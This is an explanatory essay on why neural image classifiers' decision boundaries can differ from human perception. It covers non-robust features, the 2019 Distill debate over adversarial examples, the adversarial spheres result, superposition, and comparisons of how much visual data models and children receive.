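# Why a model's decisions need not match human perception, and what human judgement can and cannot test

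## What it means to compare a model's decisions with a person's

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training program gradually adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of examples, the training set. Developers then measure accuracy, the share of correct labels, on a test set kept out of training. People can do the same task by looking at a photograph and naming what is in it, so their answers can be compared with a model's. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that models now match or exceed human accuracy on clear images. But a change to an image that is too small for anyone to see can turn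 a model's correct answer into a wrong one.

Most of the research on this mismatch concerns images, where it is easy to show a person and a model the same thing. The basic ideas also apply to sound and text.

### How much of the input space a training set covers

A network receives a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size in this research, has 50,176 pixels with three values each (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers in total. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. If each value can take 256 levels, as in an ordinary image file, the number of possible images has about 362,500 digits.

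Training sets are tiny by comparison. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times the largest set reported until then, and shrank every image to 224 × 224 pixels. A hundred billion has twelve digits. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes a set of over 15 billion pairs, filtered from more than 100 billion social media images and videos.

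But the raw count exaggerates the problem, because nearly all possible images are coloured static, which no classifier needs to get right. It is more useful to ask whether a new, ordinary photograph falls among the training photographs. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines this as lying inside the convex hull of the training set, which is the region containing every weighted average of its points. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, this requires roughly $2^{d/2}/d$ training points, by a known theorem. With 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion, a hundred times the largest set above.

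The researchers also tested real photographs, because these are not spread evenly through a ball. They passed pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, through a trained network that condenses each picture to 512 numbers, and kept only a few of those numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

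Models still do well on new photographs, and Balestriero and colleagues take this as a reason to stop treating extrapolation as a sign of trouble. But the training examples cannot determine the answer for a new image just by surrounding it. The answer also depends on how the network extends the pattern beyond its examples, and a person might extend the same pattern differently.

### Boundaries, features and representations

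A network usually computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest. The decision boundary is the surface in the input space where the answer changes from one class to another. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ as the set of inputs on which the two scores tie:

$$B_{ij} = \{x : f_i(x) = f_j(x)\}$$

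Where two classes have equal scores, the network's answer changes only if no third class scores higher. Anyone who knew where all the boundaries between labels lay, and which label belonged on each side, would know the network's answer to every input.

These decision boundaries lie close to ordinary images. Paiton and colleagues took 100 small photographs that their networks classified correctly. For each one, they searched for the shortest change that would cross a boundary, then for the shortest change at right angles to the first, and so on. For a network trained in the standard way, the changes were still hard to see after about fifty directions. The search was approximate and can only overestimate the distances, so the boundaries may be even closer.

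A person has something like a decision boundary in the same space. An experimenter could alter a picture of a cat in small steps and note where a viewer starts to answer "dog". Nobody can write down a formula for a person's boundary, so experimenters can only probe it one picture at a time, with viewers who tire and sometimes disagree with each other.

A feature is any function that turns an input into a number. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give the example of how "furry" an image is. In their simplified model, a two-class classifier takes a weighted sum of the features, adds a constant, and chooses a class according to whether the total is positive or negative. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, whether or not a person can see it. Some useful features are non-robust, which means that a very small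 change to the input can reverse them.

A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes at some intermediate stage for a given input. Like the image, it is a point in a space, though usually one with far fewer dimensions, and inputs whose points lie near each other count as similar for the network. Psychologists study the human counterpart by asking people which things look alike, and neuroscientists study it by recording brain activity. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems treat the same pairs of things as similar. This usage follows *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023). Representational alignment differs from having the same values, because a system could group objects exactly as people do and still serve a purpose they would reject.

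### Two boundaries that fit the same examples

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset for training a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape and a rule based on location both fit this dataset. They give identical answers on the training pictures and on any test pictures made in the same way. But if a star appears at the top left, the shape rule classifies it as a star and the location rule classifies it as a moon.

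The network in the experiment had learned to rely on location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters varied the positions. Most people would have gone by shape, but nothing in the labels favoured shape over location. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

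Moving the stars is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system learned from and those it is tested on. The term is clear for a model, because its training data can in principle be listed, but no such list exists for a person. Xu and colleagues get around this by measuring how far human accuracy drops from its level on undistorted pictures. Of 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, seven made no statistically significant difference to people's accuracy. In eleven others, people did no better than guessing, so a model that fails in those is failing at something people cannot do either.

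An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Whether the model is wrong depends on the correct answer to the task, which may differ from a person's judgement. For example, arithmetic determines whether a number is prime, whatever a hurried person guesses. People often define adversarial examples as inputs on which a model's mistake also differs from human judgement, but Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, object that this definition would make adversarial examples for humans impossible.

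### Same answers, same errors, same internal organisation

"The model sees what we see" can mean at least three things, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the model and people give the same answers on ordinary inputs. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) puts both human and network accuracy at about 96% on unmodified ImageNet photographs. Suppose a person and a model each get 96 out of 100 photographs right, but miss different ones. They still give the same, correct answer on 92. Two observers with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would also agree on about 92. High agreement on easy pictures therefore shows very little beyond the fact that both are good at the task.

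Equal accuracy does not show that a model and a person make the same decisions. Even two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting weights, can reach the same accuracy and still disagree about individual inputs. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) examines this effect, which is called churn.

A stronger claim is that the model and people share errors, meaning that they go wrong on the same items more often than expected from their accuracies alone (error consistency), or even that they give the same wrong label. Testing this requires difficult pictures, since easy ones produce hardly any errors to compare. The fair reference point is the agreement between one person and another. On the distorted images that Xu and colleagues analysed, no model came close to that level of agreement overall.

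Even if a model made exactly the same errors as a person, the two could still reach their decisions differently. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which go through different steps but always return the same list. The example extends to errors. If both programs compared numbers by their first digit, as in alphabetical order, both would put 10 before 9 and make all the same errors, while still sorting by different steps.

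The same is true of networks, and in a simple case there is a proof. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks that multiply the input $x$ by one table of weights, $W_1$, to get a representation, and then by a second table, $W_2$, to get the output $W_2W_1x$. Take any invertible table $Q$. Replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The two changes cancel,

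$$W_2Q^{-1}QW_1x = W_2W_1x,$$

so every output stays as it was, including every wrong one. The representation does not stay as it was. If $Q$ multiplies the first internal number by ten, two inputs that differed only in that number are now ten times as far apart. There is a lot of room for this sort of thing. In a task about items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that arranged the items' internal points in the shape of an elephant, with no increase in error on the training data.

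The same analysis shows that this freedom has limits. If a network has to keep working when random noise disturbs its weights, its representation must reflect the structure of the task. Similar representations in two systems may therefore be a clue that both had to meet a requirement like this, which we could not tell from their answers alone.

A shared representation doesn't guarantee shared answers either. If we swap the final weights for the two classes in a network that tells stars from moons, its internal representation stays the same but every answer flips. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that a complete model of the brain should match it in both behaviour and internal representation. On both measures, the model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another.

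### Four jobs for human judgement

Machine learning relies on human judgement at several points, and it is not always obvious which one is at issue.

People's most familiar job is supplying labels. Wang and colleagues recount that early sets of captioned images stayed small because paying people to annotate them was expensive. Later sets mostly use text that was already on the web. The 15 billion pairs in *Xray-Visual Models*, for example, come from public Facebook and Instagram posts. People wrote this text too, but they weren't trying to label anything, and even careful annotators make mistakes.

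Human performance also sets the "human-level" score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. This score is often missing: *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found a human baseline in 146 of 451 papers. The score also depends on who took the test and under what conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), which tested people on abstract visual puzzles, warns that its average describes online workers paid at a particular rate, and that bonuses for correct answers or a broader sample might have changed it. Whether any person could solve a given puzzle is a separate question, and the answer probably depends less on who is tested and how they are paid.

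Someone also has to decide which of a model's answers count as mistakes. This is easy for prime numbers but harder for an altered photograph, which is probably no longer a photograph of any real scene. Elsayed and colleagues assume that the model is wrong if its label differs from the one people gave the unaltered picture. The star-and-moon network raises the same difficulty. It made no error on any picture like those in its training set, and the judgement that it learned the wrong rule depends on what people intended it to learn. Geirhos and colleagues, who call location a shortcut, accept that the intended solution depends on who is judging. In cases like these, human judgement partly creates the standard for a mistake, rather than only reporting a fact that would hold anyway.

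The last use of human judgement is to grade a model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions are used to train the first. What kind of feedback to ask people for is still an open question, according to Muttenthaler and colleagues. The second model is also a learned function of its inputs, so it can match the raters on every output they saw and still differ from them on outputs they didn't see.

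When a model and people agree on ordinary inputs, how far do they also agree on the rest of the input space? Where they disagree, is the model wrong, or is it using a real pattern that people cannot perceive? Can human judgement distinguish these two cases?

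## Why the same labels allow different decision boundaries

The star-and-moon network fit its labels using a rule that nobody intended. There is a general three-step argument that trained networks should do this often, even on ordinary photographs.

Labels determine a network's output only at the labelled images. If a network classifies every training image correctly, changing its output in a region of the input space that contains none of those images gives a different classifier that fits the labels equally well. Adding training images leaves fewer such regions but never eliminates them. Most of the input space consists of images that no camera would take, so even labelling every photograph in the world would leave most of the decision boundary unspecified. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one rule.

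When the labels allow more than one decision boundary, the network's design and training procedure determine which one it learns. That boundary might happen to match the one a person would draw, but the other two steps give reasons not to count on it.

The second step is that training rewards any pattern that predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues make this precise for two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. They scale every feature $f$ so that its average is zero and its variance is one, and call it $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

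$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over ordinary inputs and their labels. With $w_f$ for the weight of each feature in the classifier's sum and $b$ for the constant, training in the simplest version of the model minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b + \sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big] = -b\,\mathbb{E}[y] - \sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)].$$

Each feature affects this sum only through its correlation with the label, so training can lower the sum by putting weight on any feature whose correlation isn't zero.

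Third, the number does not depend on whether people can see the feature. A tail or a pair of ears scores no higher than a speckle that predicts "cat" equally well.

To describe what an attacker can do, Ilyas and colleagues add a second definition. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the set of changes that the attacker may make to $x$. A useful feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma,$$

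where $\inf$ picks out the worst value the attacker can reach. A useful feature is non-robust if this fails for every $\gamma \ge 0$, so that the attacker can wipe out its correlation with the label or reverse it. Eyesight appears nowhere in the definition. It comes in through $\Delta$, which researchers usually choose so that a viewer would not notice the change.

The argument shows that a network can use patterns people cannot perceive, if the data contain those patterns and the network is able to compute them. Experiments are needed to determine whether photographs contain such patterns.

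### One clear signal and ten thousand faint ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an artificial example of how much such patterns could matter. The specific numbers here are added for illustration. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One visible feature is also $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features are faint, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 1.

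The sign of a single faint feature matches the label with probability $\Phi(0.03)$, only about 51%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging 10,000 of these features leaves the mean at $0.03y$ but divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label with probability $\Phi(3)$, or 99.87%.

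An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.06 can lower the visible feature from 1 only to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign. But the attacker can also shift each faint feature's mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which is its mean for the other class.

| Classifier uses | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| the visible feature | 95% | 95% |
| one faint feature | 51.2% | 48.8% |
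| the average of all faint features | 99.87% | 0.13% |

The direction of the changes matters more than their size. If each faint feature moved up or down by 0.06 at random, the changes would almost cancel, and the average would typically shift by only 0.0006. This is one way a classifier can tolerate random noise but still fail on a much smaller change designed to cause an error.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that using both kinds of feature cannot make a highly accurate classifier robust to the attack. The visible feature is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, where the faint features indicate the correct class. A classifier with 99% accuracy must follow the faint features on at least four fifths of those inputs. After the attack, the features conflict on 95% of inputs, and the visible feature is now correct, but the classifier still follows the faint ones at least four times out of five. Its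 accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%. More data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself.

Suppose a person can see only the first feature. Averaging the faint features makes the classifier more accurate than the person but also far easier to fool. On ordinary inputs where the two disagree, the classifier is nearly always right. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain why models beat people on some benchmarks.

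In a check on real data, simple linear classifiers trained in the ordinary way on handwritten digits gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, and adding more such pixels raised accuracy and lowered robustness. Still, a result for normal distributions may not carry over to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a problem with normally distributed data where, unlike with real images, a classifier reaches perfect accuracy on ordinary test data even though an arbitrarily strong attacker has altered its training data.

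### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues looked for useful non-robust features in real photographs. They used CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes, and a part of ImageNet that they grouped into nine broad classes such as "dog" and "insect".

The researchers first trained a network in the ordinary way. For each training image, they chose a new target class and searched for a small change that made the network assign the image to that class. On CIFAR-10, the limit allowed an average change of about two brightness levels out of 255 per colour value. They then labelled the altered image with the target class. A picture of a bird altered towards "cat" still looked like a bird to a person, but now carried the label "cat". They trained a new network on these altered images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

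If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the second should have learned nothing of use. With target classes chosen at random, it reached 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on the ImageNet classes. Networks trained on the original data scored 95.3% and 96.6%. (The ImageNet figures have a less obvious baseline, because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original categories behind the nine classes.)

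In a harder version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every deer "dog". A network could have fit these labels perfectly using only the visible content, but it would then have called ordinary birds cats and scored close to zero on the test. The trained network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on ImageNet, so it had learned enough of the invisible association to classify many ordinary pictures correctly.

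Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment as a control. They took a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which a program repeatedly finds the most damaging small change to each training image and adjusts the weights to withstand it. They then built a new training set that contained, as nearly as possible, only the features this robust network used. For each original image, they altered an unrelated picture until the robust network's representation of it matched that of the original, and gave the new picture the original's label. For comparison, they built a second set in the same way using an ordinary network. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for two attack strengths.

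| Training | Ordinary images | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training on the robust network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training on the ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

In the third row, the network was trained in the ordinary way and only the pictures had changed, yet it withstood many of the attacks. Ilyas and colleagues infer that vulnerability comes at least partly from the data. They also call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, because these features count as brittle only by a standard of similarity that people have chosen.

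Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets on five sets of small medical images and found the result there too. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, the network trained on relabelled pictures reached 59.24% accuracy, against 11% for guessing. They also measured how using these features affects accuracy when images are distorted. On clean tissue images, an ordinary network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. With blur, noise and similar distortions, the ordinary network scored only 24.89%, while the adversarially trained one scored 45.78%. A pattern can therefore predict the label well in one set of images and poorly after a modest distribution shift.

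### The rival explanation: a badly learned boundary

Perhaps the network's decision boundary is just wrong in places that ordinary tests never reach, and there is no hidden signal. The clearest case for this explanation is in Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*.

Gilmer and colleagues used a task with two classes of points in 500 dimensions. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1, and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Only a point's distance from the centre determines its class, so the data hold no subtle cue for a network to find, and a formula gives the correct answer for every point. The researchers trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors when tested on 20 million more.

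They then searched for errors deliberately, staying exactly on the spheres, and found them at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Almost every point had an error nearby, even though errors were too rare to find by chance.

A simpler network shows how this can happen. It rotates the input, computes $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$ over the 500 coordinates, and assigns the point to the inner sphere if the total is below 1. It classifies every point correctly exactly when every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients lay outside that range, though the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. At a typical point the coordinates are of similar size, so the total depends on the average coefficient, and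 coefficients that are too high cancel those that are too low. An attacker moves the point towards the axes where the coefficients are wrong. With unlimited training data, the same network learned all 500 coefficients correctly and the adversarial examples disappeared.

Gilmer and colleagues also prove that some vulnerability here is unavoidable for any classifier that makes errors at all. If it gets a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

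$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

in $n$ dimensions. An error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions gives about 0.10. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point we choose as the pole. Even if we pack all the errors into a cap around one pole, a cap that holds 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, and so comes close to nearly everything.

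In this task the model is simply wrong, and its errors can't be defended as responses to patterns that people don't see. But the theorem is about spheres, and Ilyas and colleagues argue that researchers can train reasonably robust classifiers on standard image sets, which would be impossible if geometry alone made errors unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly argues that real images are not spread evenly over a sphere and that the geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. A badly drawn boundary also doesn't explain why a second network could learn to recognise real birds from the first network's mistakes.

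### The exchange in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, along with the group's replies. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that both independently replicated the relabelling experiment, and that no attempt to replicate it failed.

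Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned what the result meant, asking whether the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. For example, an attack that pushes a picture towards "frog" could make it very slightly greener. He trained a linear classifier on the relabelled pictures using only ten features that he could prove were robust. With random targets it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so some of the original result probably comes from such traces. With fixed targets it scored 6.81%, which is below chance. The original 43.7% for fixed targets therefore seems less likely to depend on these traces than the higher figure for random targets.

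*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can train on unaltered images that are all mislabelled and still do well on the ordinary test set, if the labels are another model's errors. On this view, the relabelling experiment is one case of a network learning from another's mistakes. The team that ran that experiment replied that such mistakes contain information. For example, a network that has linked green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and a network trained on its labels will learn the same link. That seems right, but it also means that successful learning from wrong labels doesn't prove that the useful pattern was invisible to people.

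Nakkiran (2019) challenged this interpretation in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built attacks that pushed one network towards a wrong class while pushing ten others, of the same design but with different random starting weights, towards the right one. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas the standard method fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with his own attacks, always giving each class the same wrong label. The network trained on these images got 2.5% of ordinary images right because it had learned to match their visible content to the wrong labels. So at least some adversarial examples exploit only the peculiarities of one set of weights.

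Nakkiran's version of the standard experiment also complicates the claim that networks rely more on the hidden pattern than the visible one. When he limited the overall size of the change, the new network followed the hidden pattern slightly more often (33.2% to 27.3%). When he limited the change to each value separately, it followed the visible one more often (40.4% to 23.7%). Networks can use the hidden pattern when a visible one is present, but which one they follow more often depends on the details of the attack.

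He added an example with no hidden signal. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is $-1$ and white is $+1$. He trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data, but memorising the wrong labels ruined its decision boundary.

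Nakkiran also criticised the definition of non-robust features. He argued that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all ordinary data, so every dataset has non-robust features and the term tells us little about the data. This is also the first step of the underdetermination argument, used here against people who rely on that argument. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, similarly shows that adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one produces a feature that meets the definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is too loose to exclude such mixtures, but point out that the fixed-target experiment excludes them. An attack on a mixture would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on the attacked images would fail on ordinary ones.

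In their reply to Nakkiran in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give up any claim to a complete explanation. They say they never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. They argue that useful non-robust features exist, so fixing every bug would still leave some vulnerability. They also take his result as support, since the attacks that didn't transfer to other networks were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing. This is a fair answer, but it leaves a much weaker claim than the title "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" suggests.

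### Whether the hidden patterns survive other kinds of training

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses the philosophical question of whether non-robust features belong to the objective world, and whether people miss them only because human eyes and minds are too coarse. If these features are real properties of cats and birds, they should be useful for more than one kind of learning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*.

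Li and colleagues followed the recipe of Ilyas and colleagues to build robust and non-robust versions of two image sets, then trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used no labels: contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in missing patches; and diffusion, which teaches it to remove noise. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to each network's representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with the original images.

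On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust images kept 64.5% of the original accuracy under training with labels, 14.1% under diffusion and 7.4% under contrastive learning. The robust images kept 88.0%, 86.1% and 77.5%, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training and carry little information about what the images show.

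The measurements are convincing, but the conclusion depends on what "real" means. The three other methods never reward a network for predicting labels, so it is unsurprising that networks trained with them miss a pattern that is useful mainly for predicting labels. The pattern is still real in the sense that it predicts them. But the experiment does weaken the idea that networks in general perceive a layer of reality that humans cannot. What a network learns depends on what its training rewards, and a network trained on the same photographs for another purpose can miss most of the pattern.

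Li and colleagues also re-examined the control experiment and found that networks trained on the "robust" images had little robustness against stronger attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255, an adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while a network trained in the ordinary way on the robust images kept 2.0%. Crawford and colleagues attribute this low accuracy to non-robust features that remain in the robust images. Nobody has shown that cleaning up the data is enough to make a network robust.

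Crawford and colleagues devised a way to sort adversarial examples into the two kinds from the 2019 debate. They train four more networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random starting weights, then measure how far the attack moves the group's average output. If the average moves too, the attack has changed something that all the networks rely on; otherwise, it has found a blind spot in the attacked network. With very small changes, a sizeable share of successful attacks exploited blind spots, but as the permitted change grew, most attacks manipulated shared features. When the researchers cropped, flipped or rotated the altered pictures slightly, attacks built to fool only one network lost their effect in about 86% of cases, while ordinary attacks kept theirs in 95%. Crawford and colleagues regard the two kinds as ends of a continuous range. Their test assumes that networks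 with different starting weights end up with similar boundaries, which may not hold for every design.

### Many features in the same units

A third explanation is superposition, in which a network stores features along directions that overlap slightly. A representation with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but slight overlaps let the network keep track of many more features. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so the overlaps rarely matter.

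Suppose feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with each direction of length one. When the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features, and it stays small on ordinary inputs. But if an attacker raises 100 other features by 0.1 each, and each overlaps with feature $j$ by 0.1, the total interference is $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$, as much as if feature $j$ were fully present. Small signals also added up in the example of the 10,000 faint features, but those were real evidence about the label. These signals are evidence about something else, and they count towards feature $j$ only because of how the network has packed its features together.

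Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Vulnerability generally rose when they changed the data so that the networks packed features more densely, and the packing became looser when they trained the networks adversarially. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that tries to break a representation down into separate features, worked better on the more robust networks. Adversarial images also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last block of the network as clean images did. Gorton and Lewis suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they can't say how much it contributes, because nobody knows how to adjust it directly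 in a real network.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which they could compute the true class after every change. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, the stored classes overlapped and attacks succeeded, in directions that closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. When the input features were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between networks, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced every network into the same arrangement.

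The effect also appears in image classifiers, but less cleanly. An attack that changed a classifier's label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between the classes. In a network that compressed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten dimensions it fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues therefore conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but don't claim it is necessary.

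Gorton and Lewis think superposition could also account for the relabelling experiment. In their view, an attack towards "cat" activates a combination of features that are useful in their own right, and a second network can learn from that combination. They argue this from theory and did not train a network on relabelled images. If they are right, the hidden patterns may partly consist of things people can normally see, present in amounts too small to notice.

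### Which parts of the argument hold up

Labels leave most of the decision boundary undetermined. This is a matter of logic, and nobody in this dispute denies it; Nakkiran even uses it as a premise. The claim that training with labels rewards predictive patterns, whether or not people notice them, has also held up well. Its best support is the fixed-target experiment, which sceptics replicated. In that experiment, the visible content indicated the wrong answer.

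Adversarial examples don't always reveal real patterns that people are too limited to see. In the spheres, the black and white squares and Nakkiran's non-transferring attacks, the network is wrong. The data alone doesn't explain the problem either, because networks trained on supposedly robust images fail under stronger attacks. How much each cause contributes in a large modern network is still unknown.

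We therefore can't tell from a single altered picture why a network and a person disagree about it. Testing the picture on other networks helps only if they are not fooled, since the error is then probably specific to the first network. If they are fooled, the networks may share a useful signal, but in the task of Stevinson and colleagues nearly all attacks transferred between networks that were making the same mistake. Unaltered inputs with known correct answers provide better evidence, because we can measure whether a pattern that people cannot see improves a model's accuracy.

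## Whether models receive richer and finer data than people

Networks get better data than people by some measures but not others. One simple explanation of why networks pick up patterns that people miss is that they receive more images and read them more exactly. If that were the whole story, people given the same input might draw the same decision boundaries.

### How much each has seen

Models clearly receive more labels than people do. The standard ImageNet training set has about 1.3 million labelled photographs. A child awake twelve hours a day would have to hear someone name an object about once a minute for five years to match it.

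Total visual experience is harder to compare, because it isn't obvious what counts as one image for a person. Suppose we treat sight as a film running at 60 frames a second, for twelve hours a day over ten years:

$$60 \times 3{,}600 \times 12 \times 365 \times 10 \approx 9.46 \text{ billion frames}$$

Most of these frames are nearly identical to the one before. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) instead counted fixations, the pauses between eye movements, and estimated that a five-year-old has seen between 10.6 and 84.8 million images. The higher figure is about one image per waking second.

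| Source of images | Number |
|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet training set | 1.3 million |
| Five years of sight, counted in fixations | 10.6 to 84.8 million |
| A very large training set of 2022 | 3.6 billion |
| Ten years of sight, at 60 frames a second | 9.46 billion |
| The social media pairs in *Xray-Visual Models* | over 15 billion |
| The largest set of image-text pairs in 2025 | 100 billion |

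By either count, a child has seen more than a network trained on ImageNet but less than one trained on the largest datasets. The experiments that found useful non-robust features mostly used ImageNet or smaller datasets, so the results can't be explained by networks seeing more images than people do.

People also seem to need fewer images. Huber and colleagues showed 146 children aged 4 to 15 a picture for 300 milliseconds and asked them to point to one of 16 icons. In some pictures, up to 35% of the pixels had been turned black or white. Even the four- to six-year-olds did better than networks trained on ImageNet, though they should have done badly if people learned to cope with such damage through sheer experience. *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021) estimated that the algorithms of the time would need orders of magnitude more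 human-like video than a lifetime provides to recognise objects as well as people do. This estimate is a long extrapolation from 54 days of video, and it ignores whatever people learn by moving around and handling things.

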